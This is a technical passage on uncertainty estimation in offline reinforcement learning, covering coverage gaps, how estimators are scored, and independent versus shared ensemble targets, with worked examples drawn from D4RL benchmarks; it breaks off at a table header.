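Thinning lowers the density of the data without opening a clear hole, and changing the data-collecting policy shifts where the data lie. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a dataset generator that does both. Its main control is the collecting policy's attitude to risk, which they set using an expectile, a kind of average that weights errors by τ for outcomes below the estimate and by 1 − τ for outcomes above it. If an action leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability, the ordinary average is 5 and the expectile is 10(1 − τ).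 A risk-averse policy with τ = 0.9 therefore values the action at 1, and a risk-seeking one with τ = 0.1 values it at 9. Once the policy is fixed, the generator records its behaviour, with a random action 10% of the time.

In one of the tasks, a machine wears out over ten states. At each step, the agent either keeps it running or pays 100 to replace it. The risk-seeking policy replaces the machine only in states 9 and 10, the neutral one from state 7, and the risk-averse one from state 6. Suppose the machine starts new and wears by exactly one state each time the agent keeps it running. Half of the random actions are replacements, so the risk-averse policy keeps a machine in state 6 running only 5% of the time. To get from state 6 to state 10, the machine must be kept running four times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 160,000. The largest dataset for this task has 10,000 transitions,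 so it would probably contain no example of a fully worn machine, even though the random actions make one possible.

Chenreddy and Delage judged the learners by their returns and did not check whether the uncertainty estimates were higher in the gaps in the data. Dataset size usually affected returns more than the data-collecting policy's attitude to risk did. In LunarLander, a standard ensemble method had normalised returns of 72, 68 and 67 with 1,000 transitions from the risk-seeking, risk-neutral and risk-averse policies, respectively. With 100,000 transitions, it had returns of 99, 98 and 98.

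The risk level mattered more in RiverSwim, a task with a handful of states, where the same method scored 37, 56 and 49 on the smallest datasets. But the policies that collected the data scored −20, 100 and 34. Changing the risk level changed both the quality and the coverage of the recorded behaviour, so either or both could explain the differences in return.

### A gap further along the path

Withholding a single action creates the cleanest gap in the data, and it shows that estimates should also be uncertain in some places outside that gap. For example, a policy might always move right along a chain of five states, numbered 1 to 5, with the episode ending at state 5. The environment is deterministic, and the dataset contains every step to the right except the one out of state 3.

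Several Q-networks train on these data, each using its own estimates to compute its targets. No target constrains the value of moving right from state 3, so the networks' estimates of it differ. Suppose these estimates have a standard deviation of 10. The value at state 2 is a known reward plus 0.9 times the value at state 3, so its standard deviation is 0.9 × 10 = 9. At state 1 it is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The estimates agree at state 4 because the data contain the step to the end.

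| State | Data on moving right? | Novelty detector | Standard deviation of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | familiar | 8.1 |
| 2 | yes | familiar | 9 |
| 3 | no | new | 10 |
| 4 | yes | familiar | 0 |

The novelty detector measures local uncertainty and correctly flags only state 3. The ensemble measures value uncertainty and correctly flags states 1 and 2 as well, because they lead to the gap, as the maze's corridor led to the unrecorded turn. If the policy turned back at state 2 instead, and the data covered that move, the uncertainty at states 1 and 2 would disappear, even with the same dataset. The discount factor γ determines how far back the uncertainty reaches. Twenty steps before the gap, the standard deviation is about 1.2 with γ = 0.9 and about 8.2 with γ = 0.99.

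Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, ran a version of this experiment with neural networks. Their data came from an agent that always took action *a* along a chain. They used an ensemble of 128 Q-functions to evaluate a range of policies that sometimes took the unrecorded action *b*. Even for the recorded action *a*, the networks' value estimates disagreed most near the start of the chain and for policies likely to take *b* at some point. They disagreed little near the end of the chain and for policies that hardly ever took *b*.

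They also built a larger gap of this kind in a grid world where an agent must open a door of a given colour. They collected data from an expert that consistently failed in certain cases, such as doors in the north wall. The data therefore lacked successful continuations in these cases, but it still included most combinations of task and layout, so local novelty was a weak sign of the gap.

A researcher who labels only state 3 as uncovered would therefore mark a correct value estimator as wrong at states 1 and 2. The label has to match the kind of uncertainty. Counts or distances at the query itself are enough for local uncertainty, but for value uncertainty the researcher has to check whether the policy reaches the gap in the data from the query. The concentrability coefficient already accounts for this if the policy starts from the query. In the chain, it is infinite from states 1, 2 and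 3, and finite from state 4.

### Coverage in standard datasets

D4RL users know how many transitions each dataset contains and roughly how skilled the collecting policy was, but the gaps in coverage are not labelled. The policy's skill is a poor guide to coverage. Across their 150 datasets, Schweighofer and colleagues found no correlation between SACo, their measure of state-action coverage, and the quality of the recorded behaviour. Outside benchmarks, the collecting policy may also be unknown, which Prudencio and colleagues describe as the usual case for offline datasets.

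Wu and colleagues paired recorded states from D4RL's expert data for Walker2d with random actions and labelled these pairs out-of-distribution. A random-action pair had higher uncertainty than a recorded pair about 84.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the researchers acknowledge that many of the random actions were in-distribution, because the robot's action space is small and noisy. If 31% of them were indistinguishable from recorded actions, a perfect estimator would also score 84.5%. So we can't tell from this figure how much of the shortfall comes from the estimator and how much from the labels.

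Deleting part of a standard dataset gives more reliable labels of where data are missing, because the researcher knows what was deleted. The dataset's original gaps remain unlabelled, however, so a high uncertainty estimate outside the deleted region may be correct.

Without deleting data, a researcher can still describe coverage in relative terms. They can set aside some complete trajectories, measure how far each of their points lies from the remaining data, and report that a query lies further away than, say, 99% of those points. The trajectories have to be complete because consecutive steps are nearly identical, so a single point set aside would almost always have a very close neighbour in the remaining data. The result holds only for the chosen distance measure, and it describes local coverage. To assess value uncertainty, the researcher would have to repeat the measurement along the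 path the policy takes from the query.

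## How an uncertainty estimate is scored

Researchers can delete part of a dataset to test whether an estimator reports higher uncertainty there, but offline learning also requires identifying which predictions and decisions are wrong.

### Three targets

An uncertainty estimate can serve as a prediction of whether the input was in the data, of how wrong the model's next-step prediction is, or of how wrong the value or the resulting decision is. In the maze, these can easily come apart:

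| Query | Covered by the data? | Next step predicted correctly? | Value correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going forward in the corridor that leads to the junction | yes | yes | no (11.88 instead of 0) |
| Crossing an open hall at an angle that nobody recorded | no | yes | yes |
| Rounding a corner where the model misjudges a small skid | yes | no | yes |

An estimator that flagged only the crossing of the hall would detect novelty perfectly, but the robot would still walk into the dead end. A wrong value also doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. If turning left is worth 5 and the network estimates the value of the dead end on the right at 3, the robot still turns left. It turns right only if that estimate exceeds 5.

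Each target needs its own kind of label. The dataset shows whether an input was covered. The other labels come from the simulator. A prediction requires a single step, a value requires a full run of the policy, and a decision requires runs of both alternatives.

### A formal requirement

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, stated exactly what pessimism requires of an uncertainty estimate. They consider tasks that last H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. The Bellman backup of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, where that value is the learner's own current estimate. The learner doesn't know the environment, so it can only estimate the backup from the data. A set of estimates Γ is a "ξ-uncertainty quantifier" if

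P( |estimated backup − true backup| ≤ Γ(s, a) for every state, action and step ) ≥ 1 − ξ.

The probability is over the datasets the collection process could have produced. With ξ = 0.05, the bound must hold everywhere at once for at least 19 datasets in 20.

The condition concerns only the error that a single backup adds, since both backups use the same estimate for the next state. Jin and colleagues then show how these one-step bounds add up. Their learner works backwards from the last step, subtracts Γ from each estimated backup, clips the result to the range of possible values and picks the action with the highest one. If the condition holds, this policy falls short of the best policy by at most

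2 × the expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path.

Γ can be enormous away from that path without weakening the guarantee.

A constant, very large estimate also satisfies the condition. Suppose a task lasts ten steps and Γ is 10 everywhere. Every true backup lies between 0 and 10, so the bound always holds as long as the estimated backups stay in that range too. But subtracting 10 leaves every value at 0 or below, and clipping turns them all into 0, so the learner has no basis for choosing between actions. The guarantee then limits the policy's shortfall to 2 × 10 × 10 = 200, although no policy can fall short by more than 10.

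Without clipping, the constant would cancel out. At the junction, subtracting 10 from the means of 7 and 5 gives −3 and −5, so the robot still turns right into the dead end.

Jin and colleagues therefore look for a quantifier that is "sufficiently small" as well as valid. Valid quantifiers can differ a lot in size. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares a penalty of roughly H/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state-action pair, with one that replaces H with the standard deviation of what follows the action. For H = 10 and 10,000 visits, the first penalty is about 0.1. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the second is about 0.005, ignoring constants and smaller terms. The paper calls the larger penalty "overly pessimistic".

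For neural networks there is usually no proof that a bound holds everywhere, and a researcher can test it only at a limited number of queries. Most direct tests therefore check a weaker property, that larger estimates go with larger errors.

### Scoring the order

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, uses only the ranks of the estimates and errors. It is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, r, also depends on how close the relation is to a straight line. If the errors are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the estimates are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, then ρ is 1 but r is only 0.82. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) reported both in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They considered ρ the better measure of an estimator's power because outliers affect it less and nobody knows whether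 the ideal penalty is proportional to the measured error.

When the label is yes or no, such as "large error" or "not in the data", the usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad query has a higher uncertainty estimate than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect estimator scores 1. The 84.5% for random actions in the Walker2d data was an AUROC.

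When bad queries are rare, an uncertainty estimate can have a high AUROC even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 steps have a serious error, and an alarm threshold flags 8 of them and a tenth of the other 990. Only 8 of the 107 alarms are right. Average precision is more informative here. It is roughly the share of alarms that are right, averaged over the possible thresholds.

Both the correlation and the AUROC also depend on which predictions the researcher pools. In an invented example, a model makes three predictions one step ahead and three predictions ten steps ahead:

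| Steps ahead | Estimates | True errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 10 | 11, 12, 13 | 13, 12, 11 |

Within each row, the estimates rank the errors in exactly the reverse order, so ρ is −1. Over all six predictions, ρ is +0.54, because both the estimates and the errors grow with the number of steps. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found the same effect in a model that predicts how a simulated robot's pushes move a block. Over longer simulated paths, the step count alone ranked the errors as well as ensemble disagreement did.

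### Risk and answer rate

Uncertainty estimates can also determine when a model should abstain. The answer rate is the share of questions the model answers, and the risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. (Papers on this subject call the answer rate "coverage", which is unrelated to data coverage.) With a good estimator, the risk is low when the model answers only the questions with the lowest estimated uncertainty. *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (Koul, Phielipp and Fern, 2022) brought this kind of scoring to offline RL. Zanger and colleagues later used a version in which an agent could reject whole tasks.

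Suppose a model answers five questions with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the third and fifth answers are wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold step by step gives this curve:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Answer rate | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |

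Koul and colleagues start the curve at the origin, connect the points with straight lines and measure the area underneath. A smaller area is better. Here the first two strips have no area and the other three have areas of 0.033, 0.058 and 0.065, for a total of about 0.157. The total would have been 0.09 if both wrong answers had come last and about 0.67 if they had come first. The area can be 0 only if every answer is right, so it measures the model's accuracy as well as its confidence.

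The other main score counts reversed pairs, in which a right answer has lower confidence than a wrong one. The only such pair in the example is the fourth answer (right, 0.6) and the third (wrong, 0.7). The score is the number of reversed pairs divided by the square of the number of questions, which is 1/25, or 0.04. The AUROC uses the same information, but it is the fraction of pairs with one right and one wrong answer that are in the correct order. Five of the six are, so it is 0.83.

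Both of Koul and colleagues' scores can be good even when an estimator barely distinguishes between questions. If all five answers had a confidence of 0.7, there would be no reversed pairs, because ties don't count, so the score based on reversed pairs would be a perfect 0. The risk curve would have a single point, at an answer rate of 1 and a risk of 0.4, and the straight line from the origin to that point would give an area of 0.2. Koul and colleagues point out that random confidences would give an area close to 0.4 if there were many questions. The constant confidence therefore scores twice as well as random ones, though neither contains any information. Without information about which questions to skip, answering half as many would leave the risk at 0.4, but the line from the origin implies that it would halve the risk.

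### Scale

Multiplying every estimate by ten leaves all of these scores unchanged, but it changes the learner's behaviour, because the larger penalty may outweigh every difference in value. An estimator therefore needs a suitable scale as well as a good ranking.

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, set the scale with a technique called split conformal prediction. The method sets aside some of the recorded transitions and measures the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation for each:

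gap = |r + γV(s′) − V(s)|

where V is the average value estimate of an ensemble. It then finds the size q that a chosen share of these gaps, such as 90%, do not exceed, and divides the ensemble's disagreement at every state by q. If q is 0.4, disagreements of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2 become 0.5, 1 and 3. The learner becomes more cautious as this number rises, with the middle of its range at 1.

For a fixed ensemble, dividing every estimate by the same q leaves their order unchanged, so ρ, the AUROC and the risk curve don't change either. The statistical guarantee covers the gaps of further transitions from the same source, so it offers little assurance about actions that the data lack. Upadhyay therefore describes the step as a global rescaling, not a guarantee for each state.

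In one run on Hopper's medium-replay data, the full method had a normalised score of 59.3, and a version without the rescaling scored 16.1. This suggests that scale can matter a great deal, but the evidence is weak. The paper's main results give the full method 101.6 on the same dataset, averaged over three runs, one of which used the same random seed. If that run had also scored 59.3, the other two would have had to average almost 123, well above expert level, so the score was probably measured differently in the two cases.

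Lu and colleagues found a related effect when they compared two penalties, the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions and its square, the variance. The two rank errors almost equally well, but squaring shrinks small penalties and enlarges big ones. Policies trained with the variance never scored high on Hopper, but on HalfCheetah they scored considerably higher than those trained with the standard deviation.

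van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what rescaling can and cannot repair for value predictions. They prove that, under a condition on data coverage, the error of a predictor is at most a constant times the sum of two parts. The calibration part measures whether predictions are right on average among states with the same predicted value. The refinement part is the error that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the predictions. If a predictor gives 5 to two equally common states that are really worth 0 and 10, it is right on average, and no relabelling can separate them. An uncertainty estimator that gives a covered and an uncovered state the same number has the same problem.

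### Six penalties against the simulator

Lu and colleagues compared six uncertainty estimates that researchers had used as penalties in model-based reinforcement learning. All six come from an ensemble of networks that each predict the next state as a mean and a variance. They calculated the true error as the squared difference between the predicted next state and the simulator's.

They collected test inputs in two ways. In the transfer test, they trained the ensemble on one D4RL dataset and tested it on the same robot's other datasets, which came from different policies. In the replay test, they trained policies inside the learned model without any penalty and picked those whose predicted returns most exceeded their true returns. These policies had learned to exploit the model's errors. They then recorded the paths these policies took in the model, loaded each imagined state and action into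 the real simulator, and checked where the robot would actually have gone.

The table shows ρ between each penalty and the true error, averaged over the datasets.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, replay | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest variance that any network predicts | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest distance between two networks' means | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
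| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Variance of the log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation ranked first or tied for first in every column. The two penalties at the bottom depend on the full shape of the predicted distributions. They did much worse, although published methods had used both.

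On HalfCheetah, the correlation for the ensemble standard deviation fell from 0.82 to 0.61 when the inputs came from model-exploiting policies. A fall would be expected if training steers a policy toward errors that the estimator handles badly, but the correlation did not fall on Hopper. The sets of inputs also differ in other ways. For example, errors that are more alike in size are harder to rank, which lowers the correlation even if the estimator is as good as before.

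The replay test is also easier for an estimator than pessimistic learning in one respect. Lu and colleagues trained the exploiting policies without a penalty, so training did not steer them away from errors that the estimator could detect. With the penalty, the errors left for a policy to exploit would be those that the estimator misses.

Lu and colleagues then asked how well the penalties detect the worst steps, defined either by prediction error or by distance from the training data. For distance, they took the straight-line distance from a state-action pair to its nearest recorded neighbour. These are the results for the ensemble standard deviation:

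| Steps to detect | AUROC, prediction error | AUROC, distance | Average precision, prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Worst 5% | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Worst 1% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The AUROC rises as the errors become rarer, but the average precision falls. An average precision of 0.25 is still far above the 0.01 that random alarms would achieve.

The four better penalties all detected large prediction errors more reliably than large distances from the training data, while the two weak ones did the opposite. On one simulated Hopper path, Lu and colleagues found a stretch close to the training data where the predictions were wrong, and another far from it where they were accurate. They suggest that model-based methods may owe some of their success to distant but accurately predicted steps, which a strict novelty detector would rule out. Some of the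 difference may come from their use of straight-line distance, which is a crude way to compare a robot's joint angles and speeds.

The simulated robots also have deterministic dynamics, which may be why the largest predicted variance did so well. This variance is meant to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, but when the dynamics are not random, a network can reduce its training loss by predicting a large variance wherever its mean is inaccurate. In a random environment, the same penalty would also be high where outcomes are unpredictable, even if the data cover them well. The ensemble variance has this problem too, because it adds the networks' average predicted variance to the disagreement between their means.

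### Comparing policies with confidence

Koul and colleagues tested decisions instead of next-step predictions, without relying on a final policy's return. For each question in their benchmark, the model predicts which of two policies will collect more reward over the next h steps and gives its confidence in that answer. The policies may start from the same state or different ones.

The benchmark covers seven D4RL environments: four mazes, in which the agent steers a rolling ball, and the three walking robots. The researchers built the questions for each environment as follows:

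1. They trained new policies in the simulator and picked four that differed in skill and behaviour.
2. They collected starting states by running these policies, a random policy and mixtures of the two, so that the states went well beyond the usual starting positions.
3. They paired policies and states at random for horizons of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 steps.
4. They ran both sides of every question in the simulator and dropped questions where the returns differed by less than 10.
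5. They kept 1,500 of the remaining questions for each horizon, although the published summary lists one maze with only 121 questions.

To answer a question, each network in an ensemble of up to 100 simulated both policies and estimated their returns. The networks had different initial weights and trained on different random samples of the data (bootstrap resampling). Koul and colleagues turned these estimates into a confidence in three ways. Voting uses the share of networks that agree with the majority. The paired interval method takes each network's difference between the two returns and finds the highest confidence level at which an interval around the average difference excludes zero. The unpaired version computes a separate interval for each policy and finds the highest confidence level at which the two intervals don't overlap.

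Koul and colleagues conclude that the interval methods do better than voting on both the area under the risk curve and the reversed pairs. The areas for the walking robots don't fully support this. Each value in the column for a constant confidence is half the share of wrong answers, as in the five-question example.

| Robot | Wrong answers | Area, voting | Area, paired interval | Area, unpaired interval | Area, constant confidence |
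|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 37% | 0.219 | 0.191 | 0.196 | 0.187 |
| Hopper | 27% | 0.141 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.134 |
| Walker2d | 16% | 0.068 | 0.078 | 0.076 | 0.080 |

On Walker2d, voting has the smallest area. It also does so in the U-shaped maze, with 0.008 against 0.035 and 0.017.

The interval methods' advantage on the other two robots is probably not real. On all three, the paired interval's area is almost exactly what a constant confidence would get, and the method has few reversed pairs (0.006 on HalfCheetah, against 0.044 for voting), as an estimator with many ties would. Koul and colleagues noticed that the interval methods produce far fewer distinct answer rates, and they call for further work to understand this. A likely explanation is that the interval measures how precisely the researchers know the ensemble's average, so it gets narrower as they add networks, even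 if the whole ensemble is wrong. Suppose 100 networks' estimates of the difference between two policies average 1, with a standard deviation of 2. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, about 31 networks predict that the other policy is better. But the standard error of the average is 2/√100 = 0.2, so zero is five standard errors away and the confidence exceeds 99.99%.

Voting also produced many ties. In most cases more than half of the questions shared the highest confidence, so no threshold gave an answer rate between 0 and 50%. A user who wanted only the safest tenth of the answers could not have selected them.

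Most of the changes that Koul and colleagues tried made little difference:

- **Dataset type:** On HalfCheetah, the area ranged from 0.206 with random data to 0.240 with medium-expert data. It also varied little on the other two robots. If the confidences tracked data coverage, one might expect larger differences. Koul and colleagues suggest that the questions may be varied enough to be hard for every dataset, or that the models generalise in similar ways.
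- **Ensemble size:** Going from 10 to 100 networks changed the area from 0.209 to 0.219 on HalfCheetah and from 0.072 to 0.068 on Walker2d, and left it at 0.141 on Hopper.
- **Random priors:** Adding a fixed random network to each trained one is meant to make the ensemble disagree more where data are missing. The area rose slightly on HalfCheetah and Hopper, fell from 0.068 to 0.057 on Walker2d, and fell from 0.140 to 0.104 in the large maze, where the share of wrong answers also fell.

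Reversed pairs increased with ensemble size, from 0.028 to 0.044 on HalfCheetah. Koul and colleagues call this an improvement, but a higher number is worse. The increase may not mean that the uncertainty estimates got better or worse, because a larger ensemble has fewer ties, and pairs that used to be tied now count. Ten networks can produce only six different majorities, from 5–5 to 10–0, while a hundred can produce 51.

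The horizon had by far the largest effect. Between 10 and 50 steps, the area rose from 0.077 to 0.277 on HalfCheetah, from 0.017 to 0.196 on Hopper and from 0.011 to 0.131 on Walker2d. Much of this increase reflects less accurate answers, since the share of wrong answers on Walker2d rose from 3% to 26%. Koul and colleagues attribute the trend to errors that accumulate along the simulated paths. The way they selected questions probably contributed too. A difference of at least 10 in return requires an average difference of about 1 per step over 10 steps but only 0.2 over 50, so the questions with longer horizons include closer comparisons.

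The benchmark moderately supports ensemble voting. Voting has a clearly smaller area than a constant confidence in four of the seven environments, and a larger one in HalfCheetah, Hopper and the large maze. The larger areas don't show that the votes are uninformative, because the constant confidence benefits more from the line to the origin.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Several newer papers also compare estimates with true errors, but they use different tasks and measures, so their results are hard to combine. Khan and Šiljak's figures for the block-pushing model are the closest to those of Lu and colleagues. For predictions one step ahead on familiar kinds of input, ensemble disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the physical error and an AUROC of 0.80 for identifying the worst quarter of predictions. By the fifteenth simulated step, the correlation had fallen to 0.22. Each figure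 was calculated among predictions at the same step, which avoids the pooling problem. In Lu and colleagues' replay test, the typical error also tended to grow along the simulated paths, which may have raised some of their correlations.

The replay test also misses a kind of error that *Biased Dreams* (2026) describes in models that plan in a compressed representation of camera images. Starting from an unfamiliar state, the simulated path drifted towards familiar regions that the real system would not have reached, and the estimated uncertainty fell even though the path was still wrong. Each step may look plausible from the imagined state before it, and the replay test would count such steps as accurate because Lu and colleagues reset the simulator to the model's own imagined state at every step.

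Other papers measure value errors. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) gets the true values in a small artificial environment from 1,500 simulated runs. It trains a separate predictor of the value error and groups states by the predicted error. For value predictors based on boosted trees and neural networks, this grouping reduced the spread of the true errors within groups by 64%, compared with 49% and 36% when grouping by predicted value. For a linear predictor, there was little or no difference. The predicted error has a sign, so it can distinguish overestimates from underestimates, which ensemble disagreement cannot. However, the setting is only partly offline.

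*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the predicted range of a policy's return with its actual return in the simulator. The ranges were wide for small datasets, where the value estimates were unreliable, and narrowed as the data increased. This is a fairly weak test, because an estimator that only counted transitions would show the same trend. The test also uses one range for a whole policy, so it can't show whether the estimator assigns more uncertainty to the states where the value estimates are unreliable.

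All of these scores depend on having correct answers to compare against, but in medicine the benchmark's simulator may itself be a model fitted to patient records. To test what can go wrong, *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) fitted such a benchmark to data from an environment whose true behaviour was known. In one setting, five learning methods had higher average scores than a sixth on the fitted benchmark (0.444–0.453 against 0.440) but lower ones in the true environment (0.364–0.422 against 0.431). All 89 wins that the benchmark had certified for the five methods were wrong.

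## Ensembles of value functions under test

Many methods that train several Q-networks compute one pessimistic target and train every network towards it. Ghasemipour and colleagues showed mathematically that this shared target can raise the estimated value of an uncertain action instead of lowering it. In D4RL's ant mazes, the shared target failed completely, while a version that differed in two lines of code did better than any earlier result from a standard architecture that the team knew of. The walking-robot tasks showed the problem much less clearly.

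### Independent and shared targets

The version that worked is Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG). It has five steps:

1. Create one policy network and N Q-networks, which have the same architecture but different random initial weights. Give each Q-network a target copy, whose weights slowly follow its own.
2. Draw a batch of recorded transitions (s, a, r, s′), and let the current policy choose an action a′ in each s′.
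3. Train each network i towards its own target, yᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s′, a′), where the network's own target copy supplies the value of (s′, a′).
4. Adjust the policy so that its actions in the recorded states have a higher lower bound, which is the mean of the N estimates minus k standard deviations.
5. Return to step 2.

The D4RL experiments in the 2022 version used a k of 4 or 8, and many runs added a term to step 3 that favours recorded actions. The networks have independent targets but share the dataset, the batches and the policy. MSG uses no bootstrap resampling, so the networks' disagreement comes from their different initial weights.

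With shared targets, step 3 combines the N estimates for (s′, a′) into one pessimistic number, and every network then trains towards the same target. Shared-LCB uses the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Shared-Min uses the lowest estimate, which extends a common practice in online RL of training on the lower of two estimates to counteract overestimation.

At the maze junction, three networks valued the unrecorded right turn at 12, 7 and 2. Suppose the policy turns right, γ is 0.99, k is 1 and each network fits its target exactly. The values for going forward along the corridor are then:

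| Method | Values in the three networks | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11.88, 6.93, 1.98 | 4.04 | 2.89 |
| Shared-LCB | 2.89, 2.89, 2.89 | 0 | 2.89 |
| Shared-Min | 1.98, 1.98, 1.98 | 0 | 1.98 |

With shared targets, the networks' predictions for the corridor no longer differ, but they are still conservative because their common value is lower. Shared-LCB even gives the same lower bound as independent training. The methods give different results when a network generalises, so that the target for one transition also affects its predictions elsewhere.

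### How a penalty becomes a bonus

The theorem of Ghasemipour and colleagues describes this effect for infinitely wide neural networks, whose training has an exact mathematical description. It assumes a fixed, deterministic policy and a task that never ends. For each recorded transition, the learner needs a value for the next state combined with the policy's action there. Call this combination the transition's next pair. Let q be the list of one network's values for all the next pairs, and R the list of recorded rewards. After a round of training towards the targets R + γq, the network's new values are

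q_new = C(R + γq_old) + ε.

The entry Cᵢⱼ is the amount by which the prediction for next pair i rises when the target for transition j rises by 1. C is the same for every network. The error ε is what remains of a network's random initial weights after training, so it differs between networks and averages zero. Repeating the update many times gives

q = B(CR + ε), where B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …

Here 1 stands for the identity matrix, and the formula holds only if C is small enough for the sum to converge. With k = 1, the lower bound under independent training is therefore

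BCR − spread(Bε),

where "spread" is the standard deviation across the networks, calculated separately for each entry.

With shared targets, every network trains towards R + γℓ, where ℓ is the list of lower bounds. The networks then differ only by ε, so each round gives ℓ_new = C(R + γℓ_old) − spread(ε). After many rounds, the lower bound is

BCR − B × spread(ε).

Both formulas contain the term BCR, which is the estimate without pessimism. Independent training propagates the random errors through the targets and then takes their spread, which can't be negative. Shared training takes the spread first and then multiplies it by B. If B has negative entries, the result can be negative, and subtracting it then raises the value.

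Extrapolation easily produces negative entries. For example, a straight line through the points (0, y₀) and (1, y₁) has the value −0.8y₀ + 1.8y₁ at 1.8, so raising y₀ by 1 lowers the prediction there by 0.8.

Take an invented case with two transitions, where γ = 0.9, C₁₂ = −0.8 and every other entry of C is zero. The errors at the two next pairs are independent, with spreads of 1 and 2. C² is zero, so B = 1 + γC, and the entry that links the first pair to the second is 0.9 × −0.8 = −0.72. The penalties for the first pair are:

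- **Shared targets:** 1 − 0.72 × 2 = −0.44. Subtracting this gives a bonus of 0.44.
- **Independent targets:** √(1² + (0.72 × 2)²) ≈ 1.75, which lowers the value by 1.75.

Pessimism lowers the value of the second pair by 2, which lowers the target for the second transition by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Because C₁₂ is −0.8, the lower target raises the prediction for the first pair by 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44. The first pair's own penalty is only 1, so its value ends up 0.44 too high, and this excess is the bonus.

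Shared targets can also be too pessimistic. If C₁₂ were +0.8, shared targets would subtract 2.44, while independent targets would still subtract 1.75. Whenever B has no negative entries, the shared penalty is at least as large as the independent one, because a sum of standard deviations is never smaller than the standard deviation of the sum. The difference can be large on a long path. Suppose each next pair takes its value from the following transition's target, plus an independent error with spread σ. At γ = 0.99, the shared penalty approaches σ/(1 − γ) = 100σ, and the independent one approaches σ/√(1 − γ²), or about 7σ. If the errors were identical along the path, both penalties would approach 100σ.

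Ghasemipour and colleagues generated random problems to check that bonuses do not require a contrived matrix. Each problem had 25 transitions, and each state and each action consisted of 30 random numbers. They replaced the neural networks with linear models, for which the formulas take the same form. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and excluded runs in which the updates might diverge. In 221 runs, shared targets gave a bonus for at least one next pair. Bonuses can therefore arise in randomly generated problems, but 25 points in 60 dimensions are very sparse data, so the figure does not indicate how often they occur in a dataset like D4RL's. The 2021 version contains the theorem but not this simulation.

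The theorem guarantees only that independent training never raises the lower bound above the ensemble's average. That average may be much too high, so the lower bound can still exceed the true value if the networks' estimates differ too little.

### A gap in the middle of a line

Ghasemipour and colleagues used the toy problem with the deleted middle third to see where each kind of ensemble is uncertain. On the line from −1 to 1, the gap runs from −0.33 to 0.33, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends at 0.75 or beyond. The data come from 40 episodes of 30 random steps. Because the policy under evaluation always moves right, value uncertainty should be low to the right of the gap and high to the left of it, as in the five-state chain. Inside the gap, it should grow towards the left, because more of the gap lies ahead. To the left of −0.33, it should stay high without growing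 further, because the policy must cross the whole gap from every state there.

An ensemble of 64 small networks with independent targets produced this pattern. With shared targets, the networks disagreed only inside the gap, as they would in ordinary regression. The standard deviation therefore measured local uncertainty and, at states further left, did not reflect the risk the policy would face when it later reached the gap.

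The lower bounds of Shared-LCB and Shared-Min were close to the independent ensemble's, closer than their standard deviations were. This is probably for the same reason as in the corridor, where a lower value shared by all members made the estimates for the earlier state more cautious. A researcher who compared only lower bounds in this toy problem could reasonably have concluded that shared targets were safe.

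The theorem is about infinitely wide networks, so Ghasemipour and colleagues repeated the test with networks of 32 to 32,768 units. When they scaled the weights as the theorem assumes, the variances became very small as the networks grew, and the desired pattern disappeared. The pattern held at every width when they used a different scaling that lets even very wide networks learn new features from the data. They suspect that the pattern disappeared for lack of feature learning, but they have no rigorous explanation. The theorem therefore identifies a real flaw in shared targets but doesn't explain why independent targets worked so well in networks of practical size.

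### Results in the mazes and on the walking robots

On the antmaze tasks, the 2022 version compares MSG with published scores for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) and Implicit Q-Learning (IQL). CQL lowers the values of the policy's own actions relative to recorded ones. IQL learns its values only from actions in the dataset. "Play" and "diverse" are two ways of choosing the start and goal positions when collecting data.

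| Maze and data | CQL | IQL | MSG, N = 4 | MSG, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
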